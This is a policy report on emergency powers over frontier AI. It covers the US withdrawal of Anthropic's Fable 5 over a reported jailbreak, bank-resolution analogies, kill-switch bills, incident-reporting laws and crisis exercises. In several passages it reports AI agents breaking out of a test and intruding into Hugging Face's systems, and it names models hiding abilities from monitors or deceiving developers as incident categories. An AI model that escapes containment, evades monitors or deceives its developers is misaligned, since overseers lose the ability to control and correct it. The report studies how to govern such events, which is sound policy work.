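In his letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not say which uses he feared. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), summarises a more specific account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly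 Amazon, had demonstrated a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that made a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that Anthropic refused.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. It also said the technique had found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic conceded that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, but argued that recalling models for that reason would halt almost every new release.

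The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the jailbreak was. In an interview on Tech Policy Press, Justin Hendrix mentioned that independent researchers had studied Amazon's report and concluded that the jailbreak had not produced working attack code. But Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, and the government may have had evidence it could not publish.

Some observers suspected a political motive. In February the administration had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. When the June order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with similar abilities. This history makes the suspicion reasonable,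 though the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are some evidence that Anthropic was not the officials' only concern.

### How far the power was improvised

The law Lutnick used is somewhat relevant to the problem, because export controls exist to keep technology with military uses away from foreign adversaries. But officials normally send such letters about specific buyers, such as Chinese firms that want advanced chips, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The regulation he cited covers military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet his order applied to foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented.

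A more basic doubt is whether using a model counts as an export at all. Someone who sends a question to Fable 5 gets an answer but never receives the *weights*, the numbers that make up the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein still considers the order's legal basis plausible, because some answers might be controlled technical information. The department could also argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers.

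The law's trigger, an unacceptable risk of military intelligence use, was not tied to anything an AI model can do. The NSA's tests might have supplied a threshold, but they were not due until August. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process for controlling an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

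The order applied "until further notice" and carried the threat of criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). Anthropic could apply for a licence to serve foreign users, but the department that had imposed the ban would decide whether to grant it, and nobody had published the criteria for approval.

Some routes of appeal existed. Export regulations include a general procedure for appeals to a senior official in the same department. Courts can hear claims that an official violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute, although Congress has exempted export control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency actions. A legal technology company that used Anthropic's models sued on 23 June. None of these routes was designed to give a quick, independent ruling on a recalled model, and the dispute ended a week after that suit was filed.

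With those corrections, the power can fairly be called "improvised". Even so, both models were off within hours. The difficulty came afterwards, when neither Anthropic nor its customers could tell what would bring the models back or what another company should do to avoid the same treatment.

### A power fixed in advance

Britain improvised in much the same way with banks. After the run on Northern Rock, Parliament passed an emergency law in February 2008 that let the government take over the bank. Those powers lasted one year. The Banking Act 2009 replaced them with a permanent *special resolution regime*, a set of powers for dealing with banks that are about to fail.

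Four conditions must be met before the Bank of England can step in. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, must first find that a bank is failing or likely to fail. The Bank of England must then conclude that nothing else is reasonably likely to save it, that acting is necessary in the public interest, and that ordinary insolvency would not protect that interest as well. Before deciding, the Bank consults the PRA, the FCA and the Treasury. It can sell the failing bank, move the business to a temporary *bridge bank*, separate the bad assets, or make shareholders and creditors absorb the losses. The Treasury can also take the bank into temporary public ownership.

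These powers override property rights, so the Act limits the losses they can cause. An independent valuer works out what creditors would have received in insolvency, and anyone left worse off than that is owed compensation. The Bank has to report to the Treasury on what it did, and people affected can challenge its decisions in court.

The regime was severely tested in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed in California. Customers withdrew about £3 billion from its British subsidiary on Friday 10 March, roughly 30 per cent of the deposits. That evening the Bank of England said it intended to put the subsidiary into insolvency, which was the existing plan for a bank of its size. It found a better option over the weekend and sold the subsidiary to HSBC for £1 on Monday morning. Customers kept access to their money and taxpayers paid nothing, but the shareholder and some investors lost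 their entire investments.

HSBC also needed an exemption from rules that separate everyday banking from riskier business. The Treasury could grant it quickly because the Banking Act 2009 lets ministers adjust other laws during a rescue. Officials were therefore able to abandon their plan for this bank in two days without seeking new powers. The Act gave them a choice of tools and left the details to them, whereas Britain's influenza strategy had been tied to one scenario. HSBC's willingness to buy also helped.

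Three differences make the lesson harder to apply to AI. Supervisors inspect banks continuously and can measure whether one is running out of money, but there is no equally accepted measure of when a model is too dangerous. Bank resolution also aims to keep the service going, whereas a recall stops it. Finally, a bank's money stays within reach of the authorities, but someone who has copied a model's weights can run it anywhere.

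### Powers to stop or recall AI systems

The European Union has the clearest existing powers. Under its AI Act, national authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk. The company must comply within 15 working days, or sooner if the authority sets a shorter deadline. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

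These powers follow product safety law, in which officials evaluate a product, hear from its maker and then act. This process suits a biased system for screening job applications better than an attack lasting a few hours. The powers also apply only to the EU market, so they could not have kept Fable 5 available to Europeans after Washington ordered its withdrawal.

Britain has no equivalent law for AI models. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let ministers direct organisations such as large data centres when a threat to their computer systems endangers national security. A minister might be able to use this power to isolate a dangerous AI agent, which would partly answer Jackson's question about who may cut off a data centre. But the power depends on a threat to computer systems, so it would not obviously cover a model that gives dangerous advice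 while every computer works normally. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers wider emergency powers. Regulations made under it lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, a kind of limit the American order lacked.

In the United States, the closest thing to a pre-authorised power is the House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. A developer that ignored an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A supporter quoted by Rep. Lieu's office argues that no current law guarantees that developers can switch off a system they have lost control of. In July, OpenAI's staff needed ten days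 to find and stop every version of the models that had attacked Hugging Face, which supports the point.

| | Banking Act 2009 | Order of 12 June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The bank is failing or likely to fail, and three further tests | An unacceptable risk of foreign military intelligence use | A listed incident, such as unintended conduct that kills 10 people or causes $100 million of damage |
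| Who decides | The supervisor, then the Bank of England | The Commerce Department | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials |
| Tools | Sale, bridge bank, separation of assets, losses for investors, public ownership | A licence requirement | Anything from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown |
| End | Usually a new owner or an orderly closure | None set | None set |
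| Review | Courts, an independent valuer, compensation | The same department, with limited access to courts | A request to reconsider within 48 hours, an answer within five days, and an appeals court |

The bill would not have authorised the June order, because a jailbreak found by a tester is not on its list of incidents. It might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face either. The list excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out, though a lawyer could argue that the exception ended once they reached another company's computers. The bill also applies only to systems that a developer makes available to others, and most of the agents ran on an internal research model. A trigger written in July 2026 might therefore not have covered an incident from the same month, a weakness it shares with Britain's influenza plan.

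By December members of Congress had put forward three broader proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. None is law, and most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it quickly, officials would still have to rely on older powers in the meantime.

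### The three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan offer a way to judge such powers in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They name three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, restricting an activity before anyone has shown harm.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal government through unilateral action, such as an emergency declaration.

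They treat these as a matter of degree. An intervention can count as extraordinary without having all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

The June order had all three features. Nobody had reported an attack that used the jailbreak. The restrictions fell on Anthropic and its customers, though Anthropic was partly responsible for its own safeguards. A single department acted by private letter, ten days after the president had disclaimed compulsory licensing.

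A pre-authorised power loses most of the third mark because lawmakers have approved it in advance. Some of the mark remains, since one official may still decide alone late on a Friday and a court may rule only weeks later. Orders made under the law can also be unfair, because a president who wanted to punish a company could use a vague trigger as easily as an old export rule.

Whether an emergency power allows officials to act before any damage occurs depends on its trigger. The Kill Switch Act mostly avoids such precautionary action by requiring that an incident has happened, although some of the incidents it lists, such as a model hiding its abilities from a monitor, involve no damage yet. A power broad enough to cover the June jailbreak would be precautionary. The Banking Act falls in between because officials can act when a bank is likely to fail but has not yet failed.

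The second mark is hardest to remove in cases of misuse, because the attacker is responsible but the restriction falls on the developer and every honest user. It is weaker in a loss of control, where the developer's own system is doing the damage, though a shutdown would still harm customers who did nothing to cause it. The Banking Act deals with a similar problem by making investors bear losses and compensating those who end up worse off than they would have been in insolvency, but the Kill Switch Act has no comparable provisions.

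By this test, the easiest power to defend is a statutory power to stop a system that is already causing harm against its developer's wishes. Powers to withhold a model because criminals might misuse it need much better evidence, however carefully lawmakers write them.

### The case for restricting early

Derek Thompson would support restrictions much sooner. In the essay that Kapoor and Narayanan were answering, he argues that AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because even its developers do not foresee how its abilities will emerge. If so, past patterns are a poor guide to the next danger. He concludes that the government must create "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

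His argument challenges an incident-based trigger, because if nobody knows what a model can do until people use it, the first clear evidence may be the disaster itself. Acting early also matters because a recall no longer works once somebody has copied the model. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* applies similar reasoning to the sweeping June suspension, which let officials stop access before arguing about the technical merits.

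Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such restrictions provide a few months at most, because rivals and open models soon catch up, and that governments will then demand ever stricter ones. They wrote before the June order, and the move from a voluntary framework to a compulsory ban within ten days partly supports their fear of escalation. But the controls ended after 18 days, and in the PHP emergency a few months were enough to repair serious flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that well-run testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

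A rough calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Withdrawing a model is worthwhile if *p* × *r* × *L* exceeds *C*, where *p* is the chance that the model would otherwise help cause a major attack, *r* is the share of that risk which withdrawal removes, *L* is the loss from the attack and *C* is the cost of withdrawal. Suppose the attack would cost $50 billion and the withdrawal $500 million. If withdrawal removed the whole risk, *p* would have to exceed 1 per cent to justify it. If attackers could mostly turn to other models, so that withdrawal removed only a tenth of the risk, *p* would have to exceed 10 per cent.

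Thompson's argument is mainly about *p*, which he thinks nobody can safely assume is small, while Kapoor and Narayanan's is mainly about *r*. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, then *r* was close to zero in June, and the order achieved little however large the danger was. Early restriction makes more sense for an ability that only one or two companies have, such as the unpublished cryptographic methods of December.

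A temporary power to restrict models has some support on both sides. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Conner wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts. An order might, for example, expire after 14 days unless officials showed a judge what the model could do that others could not.

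Such a deadline would work only if the government had people ready to test the model. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the Trump administration had done "no preparatory work" and had not hired the necessary experts, PYMNTS reported. Without those experts, a 14-day order could expire before anyone in government had determined whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

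## What the cases share: powers, exercises and information-sharing

The seven cases involve different technologies and kinds of harm, but each response depended on who had authority to act, whether they had practised, and how information reached them. The table shows what was in place beforehand.

| Case | Authority | Rehearsal | Shared information | Difference it made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | CrowdStrike could withdraw its own update | Some British financial firms had rehearsed | Companies and agencies could publish guidance quickly | Prepared firms restored their main services first |
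| Deepfake payment fraud, 2024 | Banks can freeze and recall payments | Daily practice on real cases | Banks and police have direct contacts | Recall often works if victims report quickly; Arup's money had gone |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Automatic pause for futures; market-wide halts set too high | Unclear | Prices were public, but exchanges followed different rules | Futures steadied after five seconds; many shares kept falling |
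| PHP flaws, 2026 | Agencies could advise shutdowns; nobody could settle the maintainers' dispute | Long practice with ordinary flaws | An embargo, which leaked | Agencies and website operators acted fast, but one flaw had waited two years |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | Each company controlled its own computers; OpenAI had no clear rule for stopping a test | Unclear | No warning between the companies, and too little within OpenAI | Hugging Face shut the agents out on the day its team acted; OpenAI missed weeks of warnings |
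| COVID-19 in Britain, 2020 | A draft emergency law | Influenza and MERS exercises, with many lessons unfinished | Standing scientific committees | The draft law was useful; mass testing started from nothing |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models, 2026 | Export rules written for other purposes | Little sign of any | An unfinished voluntary framework | The models went off within hours, but nobody knew what would bring them back |

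Authority made the clearest difference, especially in the automatic pause at the Chicago exchange. Information helped much less when people had no way to decide what to do with it, as with PHP's older flaw and OpenAI's early alerts.

The evidence is weakest for rehearsal, because the only large formal exercises in the table are Britain's, and officials did not finish acting on many of the lessons from them. We also can't cleanly separate the effects of powers, exercises and information-sharing using seven cases. Banks, for example, have freezing powers, direct contacts and daily practice, so their record doesn't show which matters most.

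### What existed before earlier crises

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) looked at the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and the international response to COVID-19. They found that crises speed up the use of existing institutions but rarely create new ones from scratch. In 2008 the main responders were central banks, finance ministries and the G20, all of which already existed. Even the Financial Stability Board, which governments set up afterwards, replaced an earlier forum.

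WannaCry is a more mixed case. It locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and badly disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Private companies and the National Cyber Security Centre, then very new, led the early response. They shared information through informal contacts, and Wilkinson and colleagues judge that this worked well. But some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. The attack was avoidable, because Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier.

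In the pandemic, the World Health Organization could declare an emergency but could not make countries follow a common plan, and governments improvised separately. The three cases suggest that informal networks can manage when the problem is narrow and technical, but do much worse when governments have to agree on costly measures. But Wilkinson and colleagues were mainly asking how a crisis leads to lasting international rules, so their cases are weaker evidence about what reduces harm during the crisis itself.

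### Agreement on information-sharing

Information-sharing has the firmest support of the three lessons, including from people who disagree about AI's long-term future. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the joint statement Narayanan and Kapoor had been preparing with the AI 2027 team. The AI 2027 team thought strong AGI would more likely than not arrive within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Yet three of the contributors spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

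Several of their shared policy points concern information:

- The law should require developers of the most advanced AI to be open about their safety measures.
- Independent auditors should evaluate systems during training and at the end of it.
- Whistleblowers need stronger protection, and independent safety researchers need legal safe harbours.
- Governments need enough technical expertise to follow the industry and respond to new developments.
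- News of safety incidents should move quickly out of the companies and reach the public.

The Asterisk article also argues against giving current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. Withholding that control would prevent some AI shocks. The article does not propose exercises or emergency powers.

The two sides agree, but they want the information for partly different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor need to know how AI is causing harm in use, so that defenders know what to strengthen. The AI 2027 team is especially worried that a company might secretly use AI to build much better AI, so it needs information about models that nobody outside the company has used. A law that covers only harm to the public would serve the first purpose much better than the second. The Hugging Face intrusion is a good reason to cover internal models too, because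 most of the agents ran on an internal research model.

Fast publication can also conflict with coordinated disclosure, as the PHP flaws and the cryptographic weaknesses showed. The article does not address this conflict. A workable rule would be to tell a competent authority immediately and the public as soon as publication no longer helps attackers. This rule would give the authority wide discretion, so the authority would need a deadline for either publishing or explaining the delay.

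Companies have good reasons to stay quiet, even when they favour openness in principle. A report can embarrass them, help competitors or provide evidence for a lawsuit, and OpenAI was facing two lawsuits within months of the intrusion. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the European Commission has tried to reduce this legal worry by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest anonymous or combined reports as a short-term substitute where competition is the obstacle. These could reveal a pattern across the industry, but they would be little use to a victim who needs to know whose agents are on its network.

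### Who has to report, and how fast

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI companies to report incidents. The table lists the main duties.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities | Usually 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
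| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
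| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | The state | 72 hours |

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced that the Article 73 duty would apply from August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its main rules for high-risk systems, in most cases until December 2027. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amendments left the dates of other duties unchanged. The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, does not list Article 73 among the postponed parts, so the duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

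However, the article that defines which systems are high-risk is among the postponed parts, so a company could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on yet. Article 73 probably won't have much practical effect until the definition applies. The separate duty for the most capable general-purpose models is unaffected, because it has applied since August 2025.

Europe has already had reason to use its powers over those models. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission had to ask for this months after the Hugging Face intrusion, which suggests that it had not received a full picture through routine reporting. An open letter that Uuk describes also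 urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers tell it. Without that capacity, an official may receive a prompt report but be unable to tell whether it is complete.

### Incidents the laws would miss

A deadline doesn't help if the law doesn't count the event as an incident. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by designing eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need international attention. They drew on public health, aviation and finance, then applied the criteria to ten incidents, most of them documented, and varied the details to see when the result would change.

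Under the criteria, an assessor first checks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident falls within the scheme's scope. Some events then go straight to international coordination, even if nobody has yet been harmed: a model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, or a developer losing control of its system. For other events, the assessor looks for related incidents, judges severity, and asks whether the harm crosses borders or cannot be undone. The last check is for near misses. Of the ten incidents, five called for international coordination, two for an alert and three for no international response.

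The exercise exposed several weaknesses in the European and Californian laws. One is that both mostly require reporting only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, for example, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft has led to harm such as an injury. But a developer can detect a theft without ever learning what the thief does with the model. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox at once.

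The laws also tend to treat incidents one at a time. At its peak, the AI model Grok generated about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Each image might rank as only moderately serious, even though the total harm was severe. The EU's rules for digital resilience in finance already require firms to combine related incidents with the same cause. This approach would also suit AI-assisted fraud, in which thousands of small thefts may come from one group using one tool.

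Thresholds can be too vague or too high. The EU law requires developers to measure an "infringement" of fundamental rights, which they cannot easily do. Some of SB 53's thresholds are clear but very high: an incident must kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Gomez and colleagues prefer the graduated thresholds in European finance, which include an outage that lasts more than 24 hours or affects more than 100,000 clients.

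Their final criticism is about harm that builds up without a clear beginning, such as the effect of chatbots on users' mental health. They propose tracking the normal level of harm and sounding an alarm when harm rises abnormally above it, much as banks do with fraud losses. Most harm of this kind is too gradual to count as an AI shock, but the method could detect a sudden wave of fraud that would not be apparent from any single report.

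These findings are persuasive about the wording of the laws, but less so about the proposed replacement. The sample is small, and the people who designed the criteria also judged how they applied. In one of the three discarded incidents, OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria excluded the case because AI had not caused the attack, even though information-sharing is meant to prevent such failures to pass on a warning.

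The Hugging Face intrusion shows how much the definition and the deadline matter. It probably fell outside most of SB 53's categories, because it killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. The category for a model that deceives its developer might have applied, but it exempts some tests. The loss of control alone would probably have met Gomez and colleagues' criteria.

If the law had required OpenAI to report the compromise its responders found on 5 July, a 15-day deadline would have run until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had removed the agents. A 72-hour deadline would have produced a report by 8 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Only a 24-hour deadline would have put a report in front of an official before OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. That report could not have named Hugging Face as the next victim, but the official might have asked whether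 it was safe to continue.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes a 24-hour reporting deadline and a much broader definition of an incident. Before releasing an advanced model, its developer would write down its reasons for claiming that the model does not threaten national security. Anything that weakened one of those reasons would count as an incident. This would catch early warnings, including many jailbreaks, but it could also produce more reports than a small agency can read. A sensible compromise would be to require a brief report within 24 hours for loss of control and stolen models, and to allow more time for everything else.

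The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* points out that "reporting is not response", since no American federal plan sets out what should happen when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold. By contrast, one of China's national standards committees issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Responders can use the guide to practise, but its publication doesn't show that they have done so.

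### What exercises have found

Hardly anyone objects to exercises, which is partly why agreement on them means less than it seems to. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants regular tests of the whole country's readiness, with leading AI companies taking part. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises the centre's September 2025 report. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend exercises to build "muscle memory", and say Chatham House's own scenarios have made participants think about the wider effects of their decisions. That is useful, but it does not show that participants would respond better in a real crisis.

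Few AI emergency exercises have detailed public results. The US cybersecurity agency CISA held an early exercise in June 2024, when more than 50 specialists from governments and companies worked through an attack on an AI system. It ran another that September, set in the financial sector. CISA used both to write a playbook, published in January 2025, for sharing information about such attacks. These attacks are a fairly easy scenario for existing responders, because the attacker is still a person and the AI system is one more thing to defend.

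RAND's more recent tabletop exercises exposed a more awkward problem, the doubt Jackson describes about who is allowed to disconnect a data centre. Exposing such doubts is probably the best reason to rehearse AI shocks now. A tabletop exercise can reveal at very little cost that nobody in the room has the authority to order engineers to isolate an AI agent, although it can't show how quickly they would do it.

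Evidence that exercises improve a later response comes mainly from finance. The FCA found that rehearsing severe scenarios had helped firms in the CrowdStrike outage. But firms that rehearse probably also have more staff and better computers, so the exercises may be only part of the reason they coped better. Better evidence would come from timing the same organisations in two comparable surprise exercises a year apart. An AI company could measure, for example, how long its on-call staff take to stop a test that goes wrong, and whether they find every copy of the model.

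The cases provide more evidence about what happens after an exercise. Most of the lessons from Exercise Cygnus had still not been fully acted on almost four years later, while banks dealt with most of the findings from the ECB's cyber test within about two years. The comparison is rough because the two sets of findings differ in difficulty. One likely reason for the gap is that the ECB supervises the banks and can keep pressing them, whereas the officials responsible for the Cygnus lessons were mostly checking their own government's work and had other urgent tasks.

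Each problem an AI exercise finds therefore needs an owner, a deadline and someone outside the organisation to check that it has been fixed. A company's board could do this for a private exercise. A parliamentary committee or audit office would be better placed to check a national one, since ministers may not want to publicise their own unfinished work. Without such a check, an exercise can do harm by letting leaders believe that a country is prepared when it isn't.

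### Conditional agreement on emergency powers

Planners want governments to prepare emergency powers over AI before a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend powers that take effect under defined conditions and let officials demand data quickly, impose temporary restrictions and contact other governments. Courts would limit these powers, and strict transparency rules would apply. They also recommend drafting international agreements in advance, and cite an American-led plan to phase out a group of refrigerant gases. That plan was ready years before countries adopted it in 2016.

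The Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposes similar powers for Britain. Ministers could obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to a model during a crisis. Whittaker reports the centre's view that the government lacks the powers it needs and relies too much on voluntary promises. This slightly overstates the problem, because the Civil Contingencies Act already gives ministers wide powers in an emergency. But the Act was not designed for AI, and ministers might spend the first hours of an incident getting legal advice on whether it applies.

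Kapoor and Narayanan are much warier, since they count emergency declarations among the marks of an extraordinary intervention. Planners can cite the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models as evidence that officials who lack a suitable law will stretch an unsuitable one, while sceptics can cite it as evidence that officials will use a vague power as soon as they have it.

Their positions are closest on information. A power to demand facts from a company during an incident restricts no customers, and it extends the reporting that both sides already support. They are furthest apart on withholding a model because someone might misuse it. Between these is a power to stop a system that is already doing damage, which both could probably accept if a law said something like this:

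> If an AI system is causing serious harm, or has entered computers that its developer has no right to use, the minister may order the developer to explain what is happening and suspend the responsible parts of the system. The minister must publish the reasons as soon as it is safe. The developer may appeal to a court immediately, and the order ends after seven days unless the court extends it.

This wording avoids most of what Kapoor and Narayanan object to. The order would respond to something that has happened, apply to the company whose system is responsible, and get its authority from a legislature and a court. Planners would also have a defined trigger, a named decision-maker and a power they can rehearse. Innocent customers might still lose a service for a few days, but the order would reach only the parts of the system causing the trouble.

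The wording would have covered the agents at Hugging Face, but it would have been useless before 20 July, when the companies worked out whose agents they were. That delay is one reason to pass reporting duties and emergency powers together. The wording would not have covered the jailbreak that led to the June withdrawal, because nobody had reported an attack that used it.

Many planners would want to go further. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest agreeing on "red lines" that would trigger a response when someone crosses them, for instance by using AI to design a biological weapon. Waiting for harm would be reckless in that case. The response could come in stages that sceptics might tolerate. Evidence of a crossing would allow officials to demand data and test the model at once, while a wider restriction would need a judge's approval within days. Kapoor and Narayanan accept well-run testing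 before release, so they might accept urgent testing afterwards, but they would probably resist the wider restriction.

Wilkinson and colleagues also want the powers to activate automatically, which is harder to do well. Automatic activation would stop ministers from delaying for political reasons or inventing an emergency. But few AI incidents have a trigger as easy to measure as a share price. Until better measures exist, it would be safer if a trigger allowed a named official to act and required that official to explain any decision not to.

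The UK Government (2026) has invited views on a coming review of the Civil Contingencies Act. The review could clarify who may order a data centre or an AI company to isolate a system, for how long, and who pays if the order was a mistake.

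## Where the cases differ and how far "most" reaches

The seven cases had similar needs but did very different amounts of harm. The Arup fraud cost about $25.6 million, while the CrowdStrike outage cost an estimated $5.4 billion, about 200 times as much. COVID-19 killed more than 225,000 people in Britain alone. Playbooks could therefore fit most AI shocks and still miss most of the harm, if the shocks they don't fit are the largest ones.

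### Most incidents or most of the harm

Suppose a country has 100 AI shocks. Ninety-nine cost $10 million each and one costs $10 billion, so the total is $10.99 billion. If existing playbooks fit the 99 smaller shocks and are useless for the large one, they apply to 99 per cent of the shocks, which cause only about 9 per cent of the losses.

These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the meaning of "most". Playbooks that halved the cost of every shock they fitted would save $495 million, while a plan that cut the cost of the large shock by only 5 per cent would save $500 million. A planner who believed these numbers would want to work on the large shock even if the work seemed likely to reduce its cost only slightly.

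The same arithmetic can also favour existing playbooks, because some large shocks are familiar. The CrowdStrike outage was very expensive, but the usual steps for a technology failure suited it well. A playbook that fits only partly can also help. If shelters, hospital plans and manual fallbacks cut the cost of the $10 billion shock by a tenth, they would save $1 billion, more than the combined cost of the 99 smaller shocks.

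The answer therefore depends on how large the worst AI shocks are and how much of their harm ordinary emergency work can remove. Incidents tend to grow when opponents adapt, machines act faster than people can decide, many organisations share a supplier, or flaws appear faster than staff can patch them. AI can contribute to all four conditions, but there are too few past cases to estimate how often it will produce a very large shock.

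### A pilot study of government capabilities

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) is a pilot study of what governments would need in severe AI crises. The researchers argue that ranking risks by likelihood works badly for AI because experts disagree so widely about what is likely. Britain's national risk assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. Mengesha and colleagues prefer a method from defence planning, in which planners start with many different scenarios and look for capabilities that would be useful in a lot of them.

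The team chose four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. Within each class they varied three features, each with two possible values, giving eight combinations per class. For cyber threats, the features were whether anyone intended the harm, whether few or many people had access to the AI capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. The finished library held just under 30 scenarios. Where several scenarios fitted one combination, the team generally chose the more severe.

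The team defined a capability as an action a government can apply to a target, such as containing an AI system already in use. It listed 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13. The raters asked five questions about each capability in each scenario and wrote down their reasons before giving scores.

| Criterion | What the raters asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes or no |
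| Deployable | Could a competent government use it in time without preparing for it specifically? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it because nothing else could replace it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | Three-point scale |
| Externalities | How much harm would using it cause? | Three-point scale |

The four classes required a similar range of capabilities but differed in how many a government could improvise. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could put together in time was 62 per cent for loss of control, 57 per cent for concentration of power, 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyber threats. Mengesha and colleagues tentatively conclude that biological and cyber crises draw partly on existing capacity, while the other two do not.

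Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. A government with 11 of the 12 might still fail, so partial preparation could be much less useful than it looks. But the capabilities that only the most extreme scenarios required were all ways to contain computing power, models, systems in use and infrastructure. If that result holds up, preparing for the worst cases requires fairly few additional capabilities.

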